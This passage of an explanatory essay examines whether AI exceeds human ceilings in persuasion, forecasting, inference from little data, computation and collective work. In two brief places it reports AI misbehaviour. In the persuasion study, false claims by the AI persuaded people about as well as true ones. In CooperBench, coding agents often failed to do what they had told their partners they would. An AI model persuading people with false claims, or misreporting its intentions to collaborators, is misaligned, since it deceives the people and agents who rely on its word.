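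Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere have since compared AI with expert persuaders (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much further opinion moved than after a chat about an unrelated topic.

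| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy issues themselves, were paid for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

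The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

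This refutes the idea that human experts are near the ceiling for changing opinions in a text conversation. Experts could still be close to the best possible at their own speed, which is consistent with the tie but not proven by it. The experiments also did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, because agreeing with a policy or giving a few pence to charity is very different from acting against one's own interests.

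The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which predates these experiments, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a technology's effects on society depend on more than its abilities, and observe that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes in such a conversation.

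### Forecasting tournaments

More direct tests of the prediction about forecasting soon followed. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. That spring, Metaculus also ran a tournament where 173 bots answered 297 questions about future events, partly to compare AI with the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reported that teams of professionals had beaten teams of bots in every comparison so far.

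The results then changed quickly. An analysis in July by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had become as accurate as superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a constantly updated set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

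A cup is a weaker test than its number of entrants suggests, because many entrants answer few questions. One bot in the spring cup came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3 per cent, but it also ranked 33rd among the only 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

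That author thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also doubts that AI is near its limit, since it still fails to open some web pages that people can read.

Policymakers may want answers to harder, conditional questions, such as how the crime rate would change if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still worse than the top superforecasters.

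A critic's essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, the evidence supports "soon-to-be" at most. Machines that match trained humans have not meaningfully exceeded them, and winning one cup against individuals does not show that a machine can beat a professional team. Parity is equally consistent with people and machines having both reached the ceiling and with machines passing the human level on their way to a much higher one.

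### How much a mind can infer from little data

Yudkowsky has argued that data are seldom the limit, because people extract so little from what they have. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), people far more intelligent than today's receive a few pictures from another universe, at long intervals, and work out much of the senders' physics by studying them. He adds that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might not rank that theory first.

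Critics, including the blogger titotal in 2023, reply that a few such frames contain too little information about gravity, and a simple calculation supports them. If the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre, the apple falls about 11 millimetres further in the second interval than in the first, so rounding to whole pixels can make the estimate of its acceleration wrong by almost 20 per cent. Three frames also cannot show that the acceleration is constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration. The predictions of general relativity and Newton's theory differ here by about one part in a billion, which for a fall of two centimetres is less than the width of an atom.

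Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would have general relativity in mind. But a reasoner that ranks theories by simplicity could think of it without seeing an apple, in which case the webcam contributed almost nothing.

The history of the theory partly supports both sides. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The discrepancy is now put at 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century, and finding it took long and careful observation. When Einstein explained it in 1915, astronomers had had the crucial data for 56 years but lacked the idea. Before 1859, no amount of thought could have told them that Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory.

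When two theories fit all the available observations equally well, a more intelligent reasoner can prefer the simpler one, but it still needs a new observation to find out which is true. It may be much better at choosing which observation to make.

### Estimating how far people are from each ceiling

How far people fall short of the maximum therefore depends on the task. The best checkers players were close to perfect, while Go players and persuaders were considerably below the maximum. When nobody can calculate the best possible result, the margin by which a machine beats people is the minimum size of the gap. For the coached debaters, that minimum is about 4 points. The absence of a machine that beats people is little evidence that they are near the maximum, since someone may build one next year.

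If similar cases recur often enough, researchers can also estimate the irreducible uncertainty. Suppose 70 per cent of patients with a certain test result recover. A forecast's error is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. The best forecast is 70 per cent, with an average error of 0.21. A doctor who always says 60 per cent has an average error of 0.22, only 0.01 above the minimum.

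This ceiling depends on the test as much as on the task. If a second test divided the patients into two equal groups, with recovery rates of 95 and 45 per cent, the lowest possible average error would fall to about 0.15. The doctor would then have much more room to improve, even though her forecasts had not changed.

Elections and wars do not recur in this way, but researchers can vary the forecasters instead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead, so the ordinary forecasters were well below the ceiling. Researchers could also give superforecasters more time or larger teams. Any further rise in accuracy would show that the superforecasters had been below the ceiling too. If their accuracy stopped rising, they might have reached the ceiling, or they might all be making the same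 mistake.

Averaging predictions can also show whether forecasters have room to improve. A forecaster who already makes the best possible use of the evidence gains no accuracy, on average, from mixing in the opinion of someone with no additional evidence. So if superforecasters and AI systems had the same information, and the average of their predictions was reliably more accurate than either group's alone, neither could have reached the ceiling, even if their separate scores were equal.

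## Comparing one machine with all of humanity

Superforecasters are a small group who answer one kind of question. Some public forecasts instead compare AI with everyone at once. In The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, from July 2026, Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, predicts that AI may surpass the sum of all human intelligence within five years, which means by mid-2031. He does not explain how to add up intelligence. The claim could mean at least three things:

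1. Machines perform more operations per second than all human brains together.
2. On any task, a machine gets a better result than the best group that people could put together.
3. Machines produce more intellectual work in total than civilisation does.

A machine could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. It could have more computing power than humanity but be good at nothing because its software is bad. It could also write millions of competent papers a year, more than all scientists combined, while teams of specialists still wrote better ones on every subject.

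### What the forecasters are claiming

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the first reading. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He assumed 10¹⁶ calculations a second for one brain and 10²⁶ for all of humanity. He also assumed that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. That spending would buy a billion times humanity's 10²⁶ calculations a second.

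Musk's forecast also began as a claim about computation. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes him as saying in April 2024 that the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" in AI would probably exceed all humans in five years. Fortune (2024) reported this as AI being smarter than every human on earth, which is a different claim. By January 2026, according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026), Musk was saying that AI would be smarter than "all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031. The predicted date was now one or two years later, and the forecast no longer mentioned computation.

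Musk has also made forecasts that need something like the second reading. In *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, Mehta (2026) reports his prediction that AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. If that meant outperforming the best human groups, little would be left for AI to surpass in 2031 except the total amount of work people do. The two forecasts are easier to reconcile if the earlier date refers to individuals. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such predictions, thinks Musk keeps postponing the same one.

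Other companies' leaders make similar-sounding claims. OpenAI's Sam Altman expects superintelligence, which Fortune (2026) describes as AI smarter than all humans combined. That is a much higher bar than Bostrom's definition. In his 2024 essay, Amodei predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. One million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, which is roughly the number of full-time researchers in the world but only about one person in 800. Amodei's claim is therefore about the quality and number of research workers, and does not require them to exceed humanity as a whole.

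### Adding up the brains

The first reading can be checked with arithmetic, given an estimate of how much computation one brain does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this. His main method counts the signals that cross the brain's synapses, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, and allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match what a brain can do, and puts the probability that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent.

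At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per person, 8.2 billion people perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Chips that perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule, Forethought's rough figure for today, would need about 800 gigawatts to match that. Chips at the efficiency limit Forethought derives from the energy needed to erase bits would need 0.3 megawatts, about what a few hundred homes use.

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, as the largest operational AI data centre. The last column of the table shows how many brains Colossus 2 could match if all its power went into chips as efficient as today's.

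| FLOP/s per brain | FLOP/s for 8.2 billion people | Power with today's chips | Power at the Landauer-based limit | Brains matched by 946 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8 × 10²² | 8 gigawatts | 3 kilowatts | 950 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 800 gigawatts | 0.3 megawatts | 9.5 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 80,000 gigawatts | 30 megawatts | 95,000 |
| 10²¹ | 8 × 10³⁰ | 800 million gigawatts | 300 gigawatts | 9 or 10 |

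On the central estimate, matching humanity would take more than 800 data centres of this size and nearly a quarter of the world's electricity. The real number would be higher, because cooling uses some of the power and chips rarely run at full speed.

Together, the world's AI chips are closer to matching humanity. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that they used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, which is roughly 3.5 to 10 gigawatts. At that level, they may already have matched all human brains if a brain needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, but had reached at most about 1 per cent of the total if it needs 10¹⁵. If their combined computing power triples every year, they would match all human brains in four or five years on the higher estimate, and each factor of 100 in the brain estimate would move the date by about four years. Musk's original forecast, which was about computation, is plausible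 on these assumptions.

Machines are closest to meeting this reading, but meeting it would show very little about intelligence. Carlsmith puts the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku's capacity at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which on his central estimate equals 400 brains. Yet nobody in 2020 could write a program that made it do everything one person can. He stresses that the right software might be very hard to create, and that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes describing its connections and had to regenerate them at every step.

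Adding up brains is misleading even without computers. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, so 1,200 mice have about as many as one person, but no number of mice can write a sentence. Eight billion human brains also repeat much of the same work, such as recognising faces and keeping a body upright. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be *enough* to do what a brain does, which depends on the software. If someone found a way to do it with a hundredth of the computation, humanity's total on this measure would fall by a factor of 100, although nobody had become less intelligent.

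### When a group beats its best member

The second reading compares results, so we first need to know how good human groups are. In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people. They had a day to discuss each move and played the one that got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

MIRI concludes that beating a thousand brains working in parallel takes less than a thousand times the processing power of one brain, and attributes this to the low bandwidth of human speech. But a group's performance also depends on how it combines opinions. Suppose there are two reasonable moves and each of 10,001 voters independently has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the better one. The majority is then right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter's chance is 49 per cent, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Voting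 is therefore most harmful in positions where the better move looks wrong to most players, and a world champion has the greatest advantage in those same positions.

In 2025, a larger crowd of about 143,000 people on Chess.com held Magnus Carlsen to a draw in a similar game that began with the pieces on the back row shuffled. Some of them may have consulted chess programs, so the draw is weak evidence of what people can do on their own.

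Psychologists have found tasks on which groups reliably beat their best member. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) gave students a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9. The students proposed sums such as A + D, received each answer in letters, and tried to crack the code in as few rounds as possible. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of the same number of people working alone, but pairs only matched the better of two. In this task, a member with a good idea can prove to the others that it is right. On tasks where nobody can prove an answer right, groups usually do better than their average member but often worse than their best.

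The ability of a group's members may matter less than one would expect. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, but neither the members' average intelligence nor that of the cleverest member strongly predicted how well a group did. How well members could read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the talking were better predictors. Other researchers have disputed how large these effects are. If they are real, Amodei's country could achieve much less than its citizens' talent suggests.

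The best human group for a task may therefore be a small team or a single person, so a machine that beats everyone voting together has not necessarily beaten the best human group. In 2017, AlphaGo beat a team of five leading Chinese Go professionals who discussed their moves with each other.

The second reading requires a machine to win at every task, not just Go, so a single exception refutes it. On 22 November 2026, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since 1859. Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours.

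If the proof is correct, a person and a machine together have done something that all previous mathematicians failed to do. But LeCun's example shows that machines do not meet the second reading if "any task" includes physical ones. In an August 2026 post that Marcus quotes, Musk limited the claim to work done on a computer. With that limit, the rejected AI research papers are the more relevant evidence, at least for the models of mid-2026. Two research teams had produced better work than the agents, without help from the rest of humanity.

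### Knowledge that nobody holds alone

Most large human achievements, unlike a game of chess, rely on division of labour. In *I, Pencil* (1958), the economist Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make an ordinary pencil. Making one takes loggers, graphite miners, chemists, and the people who build saws and ships, and most of them know almost nothing about each other's work.

People specialise partly because learning is slow. If a field takes five years to master, someone with a 40-year career can master at most eight, and mastering all eight would leave no time to use what they learned. A language model trains on every field at once, so in this respect one machine can be more like a civilisation than a person. It also starts with humanity's written record, including the results of experiments that nobody now has to repeat.

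But much of what people know is not in that record. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out in 1945 that an economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. A nurse may know that one patient hides his pills, and a mechanic may hear which of two identical engines is about to fail. This knowledge is scattered among billions of people and goes out of date quickly. A machine could get it only from sensors or from the people themselves.

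People produced everything the machine learned from, so one could say that humanity has only been beaten by its own work in another form. That does not matter if performance is what counts, but the second reading still has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tools the people may use. If the best human group may use the machine, it can always submit the machine's answer and so can never do worse. If it may use no tools at all, it has to design an aircraft without a calculator.

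### Whether copies work well together

As MIRI observes, one advantage a population of machines would have over a human group is that a program's knowledge can be copied, whereas people have to teach every newborn from the beginning. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection that carries ten billion bits a second can copy it in less than half an hour. People convey about 39 bits a second when they speak, according to a 2019 study of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, so the connection is about 250 million times faster.

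Copies of a model can also combine what they learn directly, which people cannot do. During training, a thousand copies can each read a different page and calculate how to change the weights. The training program averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each copy learns something from all thousand pages. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton considers this a major advantage of digital minds over biological ones. However, companies mostly use this method in training. Once a model is in use, its copies usually exchange text, much as people do, and what one copy learns on a job does not normally reach the others.

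Copies have a weakness that human groups have to a lesser degree, which is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose N forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging those of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

forecasters whose errors are independent. If ρ is 0.5, a million copies are worth only two independent forecasters. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. These were different models, and copies of one model are probably more alike.

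Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into this problem in an experiment he described in February 2026. He had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The compiler grew to 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000 and could compile the Linux operating system. The copies worked well together while there were many separate tests to fix. But compiling Linux was one large task, so every copy found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle a random selection of the files, which left different bugs for different copies.

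More systematic tests have also found that the benefit depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team. A team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on a planning task where each step depended on the last.

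*CooperBench* (Khatua and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same program, one each, and let them message each other. On average, the pairs succeeded about 30 per cent less often than one agent doing both jobs. Many of the messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents often did not do what they had told their partners they would.

So far, groups of agents have cooperated well mainly when a person or a coordinating program has divided up the work. The models in these tests had little training in teamwork, so the results don't show that copies are inherently bad at cooperating. Companies can train them for it, much as they trained them to write code. Even now, copies are cheap enough that using more of them can make up for some inefficiency. If a task can be divided, a team of 1,000 copies that wastes 90 per cent of its effort still does the work of 100.

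### Counting everything that civilisation produces

The third reading requires a measure of intellectual output, and easy measures such as word counts are poor. In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues found that American and Mexican students spoke about 16,000 words a day. At that rate, humanity would speak about 130 trillion words a day. In October 2025 Google said that its systems were processing 1.3 quadrillion word fragments a month, or roughly 30 trillion words a day, counting both input and output. One company's machines may thus have been handling about a quarter as many words as humanity speaks, but that doesn't show that they were doing a quarter of its thinking.

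Counting published papers or proofs has the same fault. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts appeared in a single day, but that total doesn't show how many were correct or worth reading.

Measuring work in money partly accounts for its quality, because people pay more for work they value. AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* reports Musk's estimate that 20 to 30 million humanoid robots could eventually produce as much as the entire American economy. With that economy at about $30 trillion a year, each robot would have to produce $1 million to $1.5 million, several times as much as an American worker. The estimate combines physical and intellectual work, and it depends on prices, which fall when something becomes plentiful. If machines made good legal advice almost free, the market value of all legal advice might drop even as people received far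 more of it. Musk also tells The Economist that money will be meaningless within ten years. If so, nobody could use it to check his forecast about robots.

A harder problem is that people and machines increasingly produce things together. Suppose a scientist working alone would get 10 results a year, a machine alone would get 2, and together they get 30. Adding the machine to the scientist brings 20 more results, while adding the scientist to the machine brings 28. These contributions sum to 48, more than the 30 results there are to divide. One could average what each produces alone with what each adds to the other, which credits the scientist with 19 results and the machine with 11, but that rule is a convention, and another would give different totals. The same problem arises in dividing credit for a proof by Alpöge and Claude, and for most of Anthropic's code.

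The third reading has no agreed test, and building more capable machines will not provide one. To test it, someone would need to know what civilisation would have produced in the same years without the machines, and compare that with what the machines produced. The second reading can be tested task by task, provided the judges agree on the rules and can recognise the better result.
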